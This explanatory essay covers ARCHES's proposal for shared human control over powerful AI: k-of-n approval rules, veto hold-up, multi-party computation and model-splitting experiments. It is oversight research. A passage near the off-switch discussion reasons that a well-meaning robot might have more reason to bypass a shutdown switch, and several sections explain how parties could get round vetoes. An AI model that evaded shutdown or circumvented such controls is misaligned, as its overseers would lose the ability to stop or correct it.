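# Shareable execution control: joint human authority over a powerful AI system in Critch and Krueger's ARCHES

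## What Critch and Krueger proposed

Shareable execution control is an arrangement in which several people or institutions each control some aspect of whether or how an AI system runs. For example, two laboratories that own a powerful model together might each keep a password, and the model would start only after both had entered theirs. The idea comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda for computer scientists that lists it as the 25th of 29 research directions that might help humanity avoid extinction. Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Their discussion of the direction takes up less than two of the document's more than one hundred pages and relies heavily on terms from the opening chapters.

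### Prepotence, delegation and control

Critch and Krueger focused on human extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They aimed to show researchers who already worry about the problem where technical work might bear on it. They did not argue that AI is likely to cause extinction, or rank their 29 research directions. On the web page that introduces ARCHES, Critch calls it "very far from an authoritative or final statement" on the subject.

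Critch and Krueger's central term is "prepotent". An AI system is prepotent if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if humans could not then stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed that it should stop. A system might become prepotent by out-researching the world's scientists, copying itself faster than civilization could respond, or persuading nations to give up their resources. It would not have to be smarter than people at everything, just as a virus can kill a large animal without outwitting it, so Critch and Krueger avoid the more familiar word "superintelligence". Humans need oxygen, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures that machines do not need, so a prepotent system that nobody had taken care to make safe would probably leave the planet unlivable.

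This definition has a consequence for Direction 25 that ARCHES does not spell out. No group of humans can halt a prepotent system and its effects, so a shared off switch for one would be useless. Shared control therefore has to apply earlier, to powerful systems that people can still stop and to the decision whether to build anything stronger.

ARCHES describes the relation between people and AI systems as delegation and classifies cases by the number of humans and the number of systems, naming the humans first. In single/single delegation, one person hands a task to one system. Direction 25 falls under multi/single delegation, in which several human stakeholders delegate to one system. The remaining cases, single/multi and multi/multi, involve several systems. A "single stakeholder" can be a whole institution, as long as it is united enough for the system to treat it as one person. Critch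 and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that standard.

Critch and Krueger say that successful delegation takes three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how the system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, and the standard example is pulling the plug. They acknowledge that pulling the plug could also be called an instruction, interpreted by the laws of physics, but say it would be a very special one because its purpose is to override all the others.

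"Control" is therefore narrower here than in ordinary speech. A committee has control of a system when each member can withhold something the system needs in order to run, while voting on what the system should aim for counts as instruction. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses the word more broadly. It proposes "collective control of AI", meaning that collective decision-making is built into the development and deployment of AI systems, with tools from social choice theory (the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision). This related work is evidence that researchers are still working on the multi/single problem, but most of it would count as instruction in ARCHES's terms.

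### Why one stakeholder becomes several

Most technical safety research before 2020 dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger thought this focus was misleading, because a single/single arrangement around a powerful system would not last long. Outsiders would want to own the system or share control of it because of what it could do. The creators might also disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never settled the question when they did not really expect to succeed or did not know how the system would work. With the stakes suddenly higher, a team that had acted as one stakeholder could split into several. The number of systems would also grow, because the creators could make money by selling copies, and rival groups that saw what was possible would have a strong incentive to reproduce it.

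ARCHES proposes a "multiplicity thesis", which holds that soon after methods exist for one stakeholder to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will likely be incentives for others to acquire a share of control, for someone to replicate the system's capabilities, or both. Critch and Krueger leave open whether ordinary diplomacy could handle the result, and argue only that it is wise to work out technical answers beforehand.

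The "or" in the thesis matters for Direction 25. A stakeholder who wants influence over a powerful technology can seek a share in the existing system or build another. Shared control makes the first option more attractive, but if copies are cheap and everyone has one, there is little left to share. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a follow-up to ARCHES, Critch expects such capabilities to spread fairly broadly, because developers will face strong economic, social and political pressure to sell them rather than hoard them, though he adds that he may be wrong. Even so, he rated the two research areas he files under multi/single, computational social choice and fairness in machine learning, at 7 and 6 out of 10 for their helpfulness to existential safety. He gave a 1 to preference learning, which teaches a system what people want and which he files under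 single/single. He describes these scores as entirely subjective.

### Direction 25 and the bargain behind it

To help ensure that several stakeholders continue to endorse a system's operation, ARCHES suggests that one could "grant each stakeholder control over some aspect of the system's execution". The aim is for the parties to stay content enough with the system to keep taking part. "Some aspect" is very loose, and could cover starting the system, stopping it, a stage of its training or one of its physical parts. This one-sentence definition does not require unanimous consent or rule out one party running the system alone, though the paper's examples introduce those stricter conditions.

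Critch and Krueger use a hiring committee as an analogy. If one member opposes a candidate strongly enough, the committee typically rejects the candidate, even when the others are in favour. They argue that this makes sense because teams work better when nobody is unhappy enough to leave, and because one member's strong opposition may point to a problem that the whole company would have with the candidate. They acknowledge that the second reason depends on the committee being a fair sample of the company's needs. The analogy is limited because a hiring committee decides once, before the candidate starts work, while control over execution has to last as long as the system runs.

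Their scenario has two fictional organizations. The Alpha Institute worries about the risks that the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha therefore offers Beta some direct control over Alpha's own use of the technology, and in exchange Beta gives Alpha similar control over Beta's use. Each side gives up some freedom and gets some protection from the other's recklessness. It is a trade, and nobody has to trust the other side's intentions for it to be worth making, although both have to trust that the controls work. (If Alpha and Beta each run a copy of their own, the case is arguably multi/multi. The authors file it under multi/single anyway.)

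The trade serves two of the objectives that ARCHES sets for systems with several stakeholders. One is Objective 7.2, "avoiding races by sharing control". When a system is hard to share, the surest way to have a say in how people first use the technology is to build it before anyone else does, and a team in a hurry is tempted to move resources from safety to speed. If sharing were easy and appealing enough, part of that pressure would go away, because Alpha could have some influence over that first use without building the system before Beta. Critch and Krueger see a legal difficulty, since competing companies that jointly control a product look a lot like a cartel. They want the sharing to respect both the letter and the spirit of antitrust law, and concede that this may first require broader progress on collaborative governance.

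Objective 7.3, "reducing idiosyncratic risk-taking", concerns risks that one group would accept and another would not. One group might be willing to run some risk of human extinction to advance a political agenda it believes in. Another group does not care for the agenda but would die in the same catastrophe. If both groups help govern the system, both will defend public safety, but only one will defend the agenda. The objective still allows risks that the parties broadly agree to take. Critch and Krueger warn that adding parties can also make coordination harder and lead everyone to assume that someone else is dealing with the danger.

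The argument for shareable execution control (7.3) is good, but it covers only risks that the parties judge differently. If two groups overlook the same risk, both will approve. Critch and Krueger come close to this point elsewhere in ARCHES, where they list groupthink among the pitfalls of collaboration and note that institutions may begin to see themselves as one large group.

Direction 25 would help stop any one party from turning a powerful system against everyone else. This benefit follows from Objective 7.3, since a party bent on misuse is an extreme case of idiosyncratic risk-taking. But ARCHES doesn't define the direction as a defence against misuse, and the distinction affects design. An arrangement meant to keep partners content can work even if a partner could get around it with some effort, as long as nobody wants to, whereas one meant to stop a determined misuser has to withstand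 that effort.

### The methods they point to

The simplest example in ARCHES is a computer system that will not execute until several users have entered their passwords. Each user can therefore veto the start, but this gives them limited control if the program then runs for months without requiring their approval again. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for deciding what an AI agent has permission to do, includes a closely related scheme called "group delegation", in which a grant of authority is valid only if enough principals approve it, such as three out of five.

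Secure multi-party computation is more general. It is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing the secret data. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* that the method divides each number into shares that individually carry no information about it, each party computes on its own shares, and pooling the outputs reveals the answer. For example, if all sums wrap round at 100, giving Alice 52 and Bob 55 hides the number 7, because the shares add up to 107, which wraps round to 7. Giving them 81 and 39 hides 20 in the same way. Alice adds her two shares and gets 33, and Bob adds his and gets 94. Together they have 127, which wraps round to 27, so they get the correct sum without either of them seeing the 7 or the 20.

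People usually use this technique for secrecy, but its appeal for Direction 25 is a side effect. The computation needs every party to do its part, so any party can halt it by stopping work. Martic and colleagues pair the technique with homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it. Several parties can split the decryption key and so jointly control how anyone uses the model.

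Critch and Krueger doubted that stakeholders would be happy to rely on cryptography alone, given general worries about cybersecurity, and suggested that some might prefer to physically separate the system's components and distribute them. They cited Martic and colleagues' work on model splitting, in which each party holds a separate subset of a neural network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Martic and colleagues had asked whether two or more parties could train a model so that each "has to consent" to every training step and every use, which is much stricter than control over "some aspect" of execution. Their reason for splitting was also different: they thought cryptographic methods were too slow for training large networks. After experiments on how easily one party could rebuild the missing part, they suggested that splitting might be feasible in "some settings" where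 training is very expensive, which ARCHES restates as "any setting".

Critch and Krueger themselves point out a gap in the last group of methods, which has "federated" in its name. They cite *Federated Control with Hierarchical Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which Kumar, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues trained software agents to agree on a schedule. Each agent had a private list of free times. A higher-level "meta-controller" picked two agents at a time, restricted the times they could choose, and let them negotiate. If they failed, it tried the same pair again, up to a total of ten negotiations. With six agents, this method succeeded, while two simpler designs never earned any reward.

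This is a real improvement as a coordination method, but it offers little as a model for sharing control among human stakeholders, because authority runs from the top down. The meta-controller determines which agents communicate and under what limits, and the local agents are rewarded for reaching agreement. The local agents share one set of learned weights, so they are more like copies of one negotiator than separate institutions. An agent that never agreed would disrupt the schedule, but it has no action that stops the whole system. Critch and Krueger briefly make the central point that the method does not let an individual unit control the entire collective, for example through a shutdown command.

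Critch and Krueger make a similar point about federated learning, which they suggest for cases where very large numbers of stakeholders want control over a system's training. In the usual version, many participants train a shared model on data that stays with them, and a coordinator combines their updates. A participant who objects can leave, but the training continues without them.

Critch and Krueger's aims are clearer from these complaints than from the definition. They wanted each stakeholder to have some power that works without the others' agreement. In their examples, this is the power to halt the system, not the power to run it. Under the password scheme, any stakeholder can prevent the system from starting, but none can start it alone. They did not require every system to have a unilateral shutdown command, and they thought full consensus might be the better rule for some.

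### The authors' cautions

Critch and Krueger warn that stakeholders could shut down their components so often that the system becomes useless and not worth sharing, especially if there is widespread doubt that it is working correctly. Stakeholders would then have good reason to leave and build a rival system, which would defeat the direction's purpose. To make shutdowns less frequent, Critch and Krueger point to research on making AI systems transparent and explainable, so that stakeholders can see whether something is actually wrong, and on moderating disagreements about facts. They also point to Direction 24, resolving planning disagreements, which looks for plans that all stakeholders can accept even when their beliefs or values still differ.

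Direction 21 helps with the opposite failure, where someone should withdraw but keeps quiet. It would let a committee discuss the system without the system observing them, so that a member who suspects a fault can propose a shutdown without the risk that the system finds out and makes shutdown harder.

Critch and Krueger also caution that the ability to shut down an AI system could be used for blackmail. Once a society depends on the system, for example to distribute food, anyone who can switch it off can threaten to do so, and a malicious actor who gained access to the shutdown mechanism could seriously abuse it. They would give such access, if it exists at all, only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make it revocable when there are signs of abuse or a security breach. They also treat the risk of blackmail as a general argument against building systems whose sudden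 shutdown would cause widespread harm.

Revocability is harder to fit into the scheme than Critch and Krueger's one sentence on it suggests. If Alpha can cancel Beta's control whenever Alpha suspects abuse, Beta gains very little from the exchange. If Alpha cannot, the power to revoke must lie either with a third party, who then becomes the most important stakeholder, or with the remaining members, who would decide by a vote. A vote requires a rule for how many members must agree, which ARCHES does not provide.

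## How rules for joint approval and shutdown behave

Critch and Krueger leave open whether a shutdown should require the agreement of every stakeholder or only one. If five stakeholders oversee a system and all five must agree to shut it down, one of them can keep it running against the wishes of the other four. If any one of them can order a shutdown, the system runs only as long as all five allow it.

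If k out of n stakeholders must keep consenting for a system to run, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop it, because only k − 1 stakeholders still consent. Under a three-out-of-five rule, three refusals stop the system. Under a five-out-of-five rule, one refusal does, so requiring unanimous approval to run the system gives each stakeholder the power to stop it alone.

This holds only if everyone answers. A stakeholder who is asleep or offline counts as refusing if the system needs continuing consent to run, but as consenting if it runs until somebody sends a stop command. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) uses the first, more cautious default in its model of how many people could jointly authorize one AI agent. The agent's chips need a signed licence that expires at the end of each period, so the agent stops unless enough people renew their support.

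Critch and Krueger lean towards the unilateral stop in one place, where they suggest letting any member of a diverse governance committee start a shutdown. This would also help with the problem behind Direction 21, where a member suspects a fault but fears that proposing a shutdown would alert the system and that the committee would then reject the proposal. With a unilateral stop, that member could start the shutdown without the committee's approval.

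### Five stakeholders and two kinds of mistake

If any one stakeholder can stop the system, good uses get stopped too. Suppose, with made-up error rates, that each of five stakeholders wrongly refuses a good action 5% of the time and wrongly approves a harmful one 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A stakeholder deciding alone would pass 95% of good actions and 10% of harmful ones. The table shows what the five would pass together. Its last column adds a 2% chance that something deceives all of them at once.

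| Approvals needed | Refusals that stop it | Good actions passed | Harmful actions passed | Harmful actions passed, with shared deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | over 99.99% | 41% | 42% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | over 99.99% | 8.1% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.9% | 0.86% | 2.84% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 97.7% | 0.046% | 2.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 77.4% | 0.001% | 2.00% |

A three-out-of-five rule performs better than a single decision-maker on both measures. Requiring unanimous agreement for a shutdown puts the group in the top row, where harmful actions get through four times as often as with one person in charge.

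Unanimity blocks more than a fifth of good actions, and the risk of a stoppage grows with each new vote. If the stakeholders of a sound system had to renew their consent every month, judging afresh each time, the chance of a full year without a stoppage would be about 5% under unanimity, 76% if four out of five had to consent, and 99% if three out of five did. The frequent shutdowns that worried Critch and Krueger could therefore happen even if every stakeholder were honest and fairly competent.

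The best rule depends on what is at stake. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modelled how organizations accept or reject projects. They derived the best k from the members' error rates and the ratio of expected harm from bad projects to expected benefit from good ones, with each kind weighted by how common it is. With the error rates above, four out of five beats three out of five once this ratio passes about 2.6, and five out of five beats four out of five only once it passes about 450. If one proposed action in a hundred is harmful, a ratio of 450 means that each harmful action is some 45,000 times as bad as a good one is good. Human extinction is easily that bad, but most harms are not. So there is a case for requiring unanimity on a few decisions, such as whether to build a much stronger system, and using a looser rule in daily operation.

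### Mistakes that everyone makes together

These figures depend heavily on the stakeholders' errors being independent. A forged test report or a tampered screen could mislead all five at once, as happened to the people who approved the fatal transfer in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. If the chance of that is 2%, the chance of approving a harmful action under unanimity rises from 0.001% to about 2%. Adding five stakeholders who read the same report would not reduce the 2%, and would cut the share of good actions that pass to 60%. Halving the chance of shared deception would lower the chance of a harmful approval by one percentage point, whereas requiring five approvals instead of four lowers it by about 0.04 of a point.

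An extra key adds far more protection if its holder has separate evidence. If the deception instead fools four of the five stakeholders, chosen at random, while the fifth judges as usual, a four-out-of-five rule still lets through about 2% of harmful actions. Unanimity lets through only 0.2%, because the fifth stakeholder usually notices the problem. The ratio of harm to benefit at which unanimity becomes the better rule drops from about 450 to about 11.

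Full agreement may even be a warning sign. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* studies a rule of the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, that freed a defendant if every judge voted to convict. In Dewan's model, a powerful outsider may have captured the whole court, which then convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty. If the probability of capture is high enough, a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence of guilt than a verdict with one dissenter, because a captured court would not have produced the dissent.

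The same thing happens in the five-stakeholder illustration. With a 2% chance that something deceives everyone, exactly four approvals multiply the odds that an action is good by about 450, while five multiply them by only about 39. A unanimity rule therefore blocks actions that have stronger evidence behind them than the ones it approves. Requiring a dissenter would be rash, because someone who knew the rule could try to arrange one (though Dewan argues that for courts this would cost more than capturing the whole bench). But quick, unanimous approval might be a good reason to run one more test.

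### The lone objector

A stakeholder who is alone in wanting to refuse has some reason to doubt their own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, the action happens too often, because the most optimistic person decides. They call the case where any one person can spoil the action "formally equivalent", except that the most pessimistic person decides and the action happens too rarely. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union often used its veto in the early years to keep out new members.

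Their remedy is for a would-be objector to estimate the action's value assuming that everyone else has examined it and would go ahead. In their model, where values and errors are normally distributed, a member of a group of four should refuse only if the member's own estimate is at least one standard deviation below zero.

That advice assumes that errors are independent and that harms are no more extreme than benefits. In the five-stakeholder example, each approval multiplies the odds that an action is good by 9.5 and each refusal divides them by 18, so four approvals and one refusal multiply the odds by about 450. The objector should therefore give way unless the ratio of harm to benefit is above 450, the same point at which unanimity became the best rule. But if something may have fooled the other four but not the objector, the factor is only about 11, and the objector should hold out at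 much lower ratios of harm to benefit.

Stakeholders who reason like this can undermine the rule. As Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* explains, a vote under majority rule decides the outcome when the others are evenly split, but under unanimity it does so only when everyone else has said yes. A voter who knows this is tempted to say yes too, despite their doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that when jurors vote strategically in this way, a unanimity requirement can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely. Sah and Stiglitz had found honest voting to be stable, but their analysis left out the tempting option here, which is to approve regardless of the evidence.

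*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends unanimity in a model where jurors can talk to each other and a failure to agree leads to a mistrial. A committee overseeing an AI system is closer to this model, because its members can discuss their evidence and return to a refused action later. Discussion is useful only if members share what they have found, so it is better for them to record a first judgement before they hear the others.

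### What Alpha and Beta gain from a mutual veto

So far the stakeholders have wanted the same things and differed only in their judgement. In the bargain between the Alpha and Beta Institutes, each side also has its own projects. Alpha gains from a mutual veto only if the harm it prevents by blocking Beta's uses of the system exceeds the true value of its own uses that Beta would block. That value is negative when Beta stops Alpha from making a terrible mistake, so Alpha can gain from Beta's veto as well as from its own.

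Suppose Alpha's veto would prevent harm worth 8 to Alpha, and Beta's veto would block uses worth 3 to Alpha. Giving both parties a veto then brings Alpha a net gain of 5, and if Beta is in the same position, both will sign.

Now suppose Alpha is two years ahead. Because Beta cannot do much with the technology yet, Alpha's veto would prevent harm worth only 2, while Beta's would block uses worth 6 to Alpha, so Alpha would lose 4 by agreeing. Beta would readily agree, since it would gain protection worth 9 and give up uses worth 1. The leading laboratory therefore has the least reason to accept an outside check, although its system needs one most.

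A deal is still possible because the two sides together gain 4. Beta could pay Alpha something between 4 and 8, or settle for a veto over a narrower set of uses. Critch and Krueger similarly suggest that two teams that can agree on who would probably win a race could join forces and give the likely winner slightly more influence. A leader with a two-year head start would probably want more than a slight advantage in influence. A leader has more reason to share if it expects the gap to close, or if it wants to slow down but cannot while a rival is catching up.

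Signing early would help more. If neither side knows who will lead and each has an even chance, each is equally likely to lose 4 or gain 8, for an average gain of 2. But this might not happen, because according to ARCHES, teams that do not really expect to succeed tend to leave such questions unsettled.

### Hold-up and the power to revoke

A stakeholder can also use a veto to extract money or policy concessions. Suppose that if a shared system were stopped, the other stakeholders would lose 100 and the veto holder would lose 5. The holder can demand almost 100 in money or concessions for leaving it on, and has little to lose by carrying out the threat. Economists call this hold-up. If several refusals are needed to stop the system, that many people must conspire to make the threat. Unanimity protects best against harmful uses, but it lets any one of the five, or anyone who steals one of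 their keys, make the threat alone.

Paying off the veto holder may not be enough to pass a proposal, because another objector may then come forward. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) models objectors for whom a public veto is costly. Each prefers to veto only if the chance that nobody else will is greater than the cost of the veto divided by the loss from letting the proposal pass. With a cost of 2 and a loss of 10, that chance must be above 20%. When the parties know each other's positions and every objector would rather bear the cost than suffer the loss, exactly one of them vetoes in equilibrium and the others keep quiet, so the group sees only one opponent.

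The most convincing answer in ARCHES is to avoid building systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm, because then the power to shut a system down gives no one leverage. It is also the hardest answer to stick to, since people come to depend on useful systems gradually. Giving the switch only to trustworthy institutions works until their leadership changes, which is presumably why Critch and Krueger also want the access to be revocable.

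Revocation changes how many stakeholders must approve. Suppose running the system takes all five stakeholders, but any three can cancel another's access. Three who want to go ahead can expel the two who object and then run the system, so approval effectively takes three out of five. If cancelling takes all four of the others, approval effectively takes four out of five, with a delay. Four out of five is the better rule for most purposes anyway, but a single stakeholder's veto is worth having for decisions that could end in extinction. One fix is to keep the system off until a new holder takes over the cancelled key, although whoever appoints the new holder then has a great deal of power.

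*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) implements part of this in software. After a persistent fault halts an AI agent, only signed human decisions can restart it, and a deployment can require signatures from k of n registered people. Changing the list of people also takes a signed decision. When the rule required two keys, all 2,000 simulated attempts to restart an agent with one captured key failed, which confirms that the software counts signatures correctly. Fernandez says the protocol does not protect against stolen keys, and nothing in it stops authorized people from signing a bad decision.

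Chandra and colleagues avoid hold-up by giving nobody a veto. People spend a special currency for or against the agent, and the model adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total. Five supporters who each contribute 4 produce a score of 100, while a single objector who contributes 36 produces only 36, so the agent can run. The agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, and it halts once net support falls below the smaller margin. The scheme excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, which is mostly what ARCHES is about. For those cases, Chandra and colleagues want a fixed safety limit that no amount of support can override.

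### Who can actually make the system run

The expulsion trick shows that the official approval rule may not be the real one. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to find the real rule. The analyst lists every route by which an action could occur, including software updates, key recovery and maintenance access, and notes whose cooperation each route needs. This identifies the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups that can make the action happen but could not do so without every member.

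One worked example is a device that produces digital signatures. Normally, one party sends a command and a second accepts it and signs, so the two must cooperate. A third party controls updates and can install maintenance firmware that signs without either of them. The minimal sufficient coalitions are therefore the first two parties together or the third alone. When Wu and colleagues applied the method to their own company's protocol, the ordinary route needed five independent parties, but a route that replaced a certificate needed only three.

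The method also counts people under common control as one person. If three of five stakeholders keep their keys with the same security contractor, the contractor can satisfy a three-out-of-five rule alone.

A group can therefore block an action only if it has a member in every sufficient coalition. The n − k + 1 formula covers the special case in which the official rule is the only route. Wu and colleagues likewise note that a veto closes only the route it governs. A veto over Alpha's system is thus of little use if Alpha can update the software that checks for it. The method has acknowledged limits. It depends on the analyst finding every route, and it does not show whether the parties would collude or fail together, so five stakeholders relying on the same forged report would still count as five.

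### Several people and one off switch

Most formal work on shutdown involves only one human. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once or first give a human the chance to switch it off. If the robot is unsure what the human wants, and the human is reasonably rational, the robot does better by giving the human that chance. The paper mentions a second human only as a possible extension.

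Research on robots with several users has concentrated on what the users want, which in ARCHES's terms is instruction. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) found that when the robot's later actions matter much more than the users' demonstrations, the only rules that nobody can manipulate are trivial ones, such as letting one person decide. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, avoided this problem when people earn enough of the reward through their own work, which reveals their preferences. Neither result settles who may stop the robot. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists control of an off switch as an open question, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that deciding whose interests take precedence is partly a value judgement.

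The five-stakeholder illustration gives a rough idea of how additional human overseers would affect a robot's reasons to defer. If the robot shares its overseers' aims and knows their error rates, leaving the decision to them prevents harm but also loses some good actions. If three of the five must approve, deferring is better whenever the expected harm is more than about 0.1% of the expected benefit. If all five must approve, the threshold rises to about 23%, because the overseers wrongly block many more good actions. Letting any one overseer stop the robot therefore gives even a well-meaning robot more reason to bypass the shutdown switch.

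## Experiments on dividing a model among several parties

An approval rule is weak if a party can run the model without approval. If the Alpha Institute keeps a complete copy on its own disks, for example, Beta's veto works only as long as Alpha chooses to honor it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to divide a model so that no party holds enough of it to run it alone.

### Computing with shares

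Secure multi-party computation can multiply as well as add. Suppose a model has a single weight, 7, which Alice and Bob hold as the shares 3 and 4, and all arithmetic wraps round at 11. To apply the model to a public input of 4, Alice multiplies her share by 4 and gets 12, which wraps round to 1. Bob does the same and gets 16, which wraps round to 5. Their results add up to 6, and the full calculation, 7 × 4 = 28, also wraps round to 6. If Bob refuses to take part, Alice has only her 1, which fits every possible answer equally well.

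Multiplication is harder when the input is secret too, because multiplying two shared numbers mixes Alice's shares with Bob's. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes the standard solution, which uses three random numbers prepared in advance, where the third is the product of the other two. Suppose they are 2, 5 and 10, and Alice and Bob hold them only as shares. They reveal the weight minus 2, which is 5, and the input minus 5, which wraps round to 10. Neither result reveals the weight or the input, because nobody knows the 2 or the 5. Alice and Bob can then compute shares of 10 + 5 × 5 + 10 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 105, which wraps round to 6 again.

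Each of these multiplications uses up its random numbers and requires messages between the parties, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every word. Steps that are not simple products need even longer protocols and, according to Zhang and colleagues, take up over 77% of the running time.

Other methods divide something different, so a refusal has a different effect.

| Method | What each party holds | What a refusal stops | How the others could get round it |
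|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | A meaningless share of every weight | All further computation | Pool enough shares to rebuild the model |
| Homomorphic encryption | A share of the decryption key | Reading the results, though the computation can go on | Obtain the missing key share |
| Trusted execution environment | A key or signature that the protected program asks for | The start, or the next step that needs approval | Break into the chip |
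| Model splitting | Some of the real weights | Any run of the complete model | Retrain the missing part |

Alice and Bob's scheme needs both of them, but not every multi-party design needs all its parties. Martic and colleagues note that the guarantee for three or more parties holds only if they do not collude. In common three-party designs, any two parties can pool their shares and rebuild the model, so approval effectively requires only two of the three, even if all three normally take part.

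### Rebuilding a missing layer

In 2018, Martic and colleagues put the overhead for each multiplication at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for multi-party computation. Model splitting adds very little computation. In their example, Alice holds a network's first layer and Bob holds the rest, so neither can train or run the network without the other. In each training step, Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the result to Bob. Bob finishes the calculation, measures the error and sends back the corrections Alice needs to adjust her layer.

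Unlike a cryptographic share, though, Bob's part is a working piece of the model, and he could try to train a replacement for Alice's layer. Martic and colleagues call this the problem of model completion. They assume the worst case, in which the defector has all the training data, or the simulator in which an agent learned, and lacks only the other party's weights. Their measure of how hard completion is can be written as

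hardness(α) = inf E[ C′(α) / C(α) ]

C(α) is the number of steps the original training took to reach performance level α, and C′(α) is the number needed to reach it again from the partial model. E is the average over random runs, and inf takes the lowest value over the available retraining methods. α = 1 is the original model's best performance, and α = 0.8 is 80% of its improvement over an untrained network. A hardness of 1 means the defector needs as many steps as training from scratch, and 0 means the missing part can be replaced with no retraining.

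They trained five networks, reset one layer or block at a time, and retrained. AlexNet and ResNet50 classify photographs from ImageNet. The other three are agents that learn by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow play Atari games, and IMPALA acts in the 3D environments of DeepMind Lab. The table gives the range of the median amount of retraining needed across the reset parts, using whichever of the two main retraining methods needed less.

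| Model | Full performance | 80% of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 5–57% |
| Rainbow, with its stored experience | 39–52% | 26–35% |
| Rainbow, without it | 70–71% | 59–66% |
| IMPALA | 39–51% | 33–55% (for 90%) |

Full recovery took about 40% of the original training in many settings, and a defector could get a slightly worse image classifier with much less. The agents were harder to recover, probably because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and has to gather useful experience again. Rainbow's results support this, since recovery took much less training with access to the trained agent's stored experience.

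These figures are upper bounds on the retraining a defector would need, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few methods and expected that much faster ones exist. Their AlexNet results suggest how loose the bounds may be. At 90% of the improvement, the hardness was exactly 0.5 for every layer. The original schedule first lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) after 60,000 batches of images, and the retraining schedule did so after 30,000. The 0.5 therefore probably reflects the choice of schedule more than the missing layer, and a defector could choose a faster schedule.

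The number of weights a party holds is also a poor measure of its power. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 of the network's 25.7 million weights, yet replacing it was about as hard as replacing a layer with 16.8 million. Alice and Bob are still not equals, because Bob has to replace only one layer, while Alice would have to replace all the others. The experiments did not test Alice's task, but it must be nearly as hard as training from scratch. A fair split would have to make defection equally hard for every party, and designers could use the hardness measure to search for networks that achieve this.

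When one party can easily rebuild the missing part of a model, the split is easier to cheat on, but it also gives each party less leverage for blackmail. If Alice destroys her layer under model splitting, Bob can rebuild it for at most about 40% of the training cost. Under multi-party computation, Bob can permanently destroy a weight by destroying his share of it, which gives him a great deal of leverage.

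Six years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed shared model governance, Martic and colleagues' term, as unsolved. It suggested that the technique might suit investors who pool money for a model but have different requirements, or state-backed institutes that collaborate across borders. It cited slowdowns of about 100 times for even the best encrypted methods, asked for more proofs of concept for model splitting, and described the use of trusted hardware as hypothetical.

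### Pieces that stop fitting together

A thief who steals Alice's layer in January and Bob's in March has the whole model, unless pieces taken at different times don't work together. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make them incompatible. The method was designed for strangers who pool their computers over the internet to train a model and want to share the revenue. If one of them could collect all the pieces, perhaps by leaving and rejoining under new names, they could run the model without paying the rest.

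Their method changes the weights at the boundary between neighbouring parts. Suppose the last weight in Alice's part is 3 and the first in Bob's is 8, so a signal passing through both is multiplied by 24. Alice multiplies her weight by 2 and Bob divides his by 2, giving 6 and 4, and the product is still 24. Next time they use a factor of 4, giving 24 and 1. Anyone who combines Alice's old 6 with Bob's new 1 gets 6 instead of 24. The real method uses large random matrices and their inverses, which the participants throw away after use. New participants have to wait long enough that nobody can observe the same boundary in consecutive rounds and work out the change.

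Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two small language models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, and found almost no effect on their predictions. With a change every 30 seconds, the method added about 3% to running time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use. It added 1.6% to training time for several sizes of GPT-2, an older language model. An attacker who had collected every layer of the Llama model, but at different times, still needed at least 60% as much computation to make the layers work together as to train the model from scratch.

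That 60% can't be compared directly with Martic and colleagues' 40%, because the attacks differ. Bob's own layers always match each other, so the changing matrices do nothing to stop him from training a replacement for Alice's layers. The matrices do force a thief to steal from both parties at about the same time. They also rely on most participants being honest, and Long and colleagues tested them only in simulations on a single machine, without attacks that exploit timing or other side effects of the hardware.

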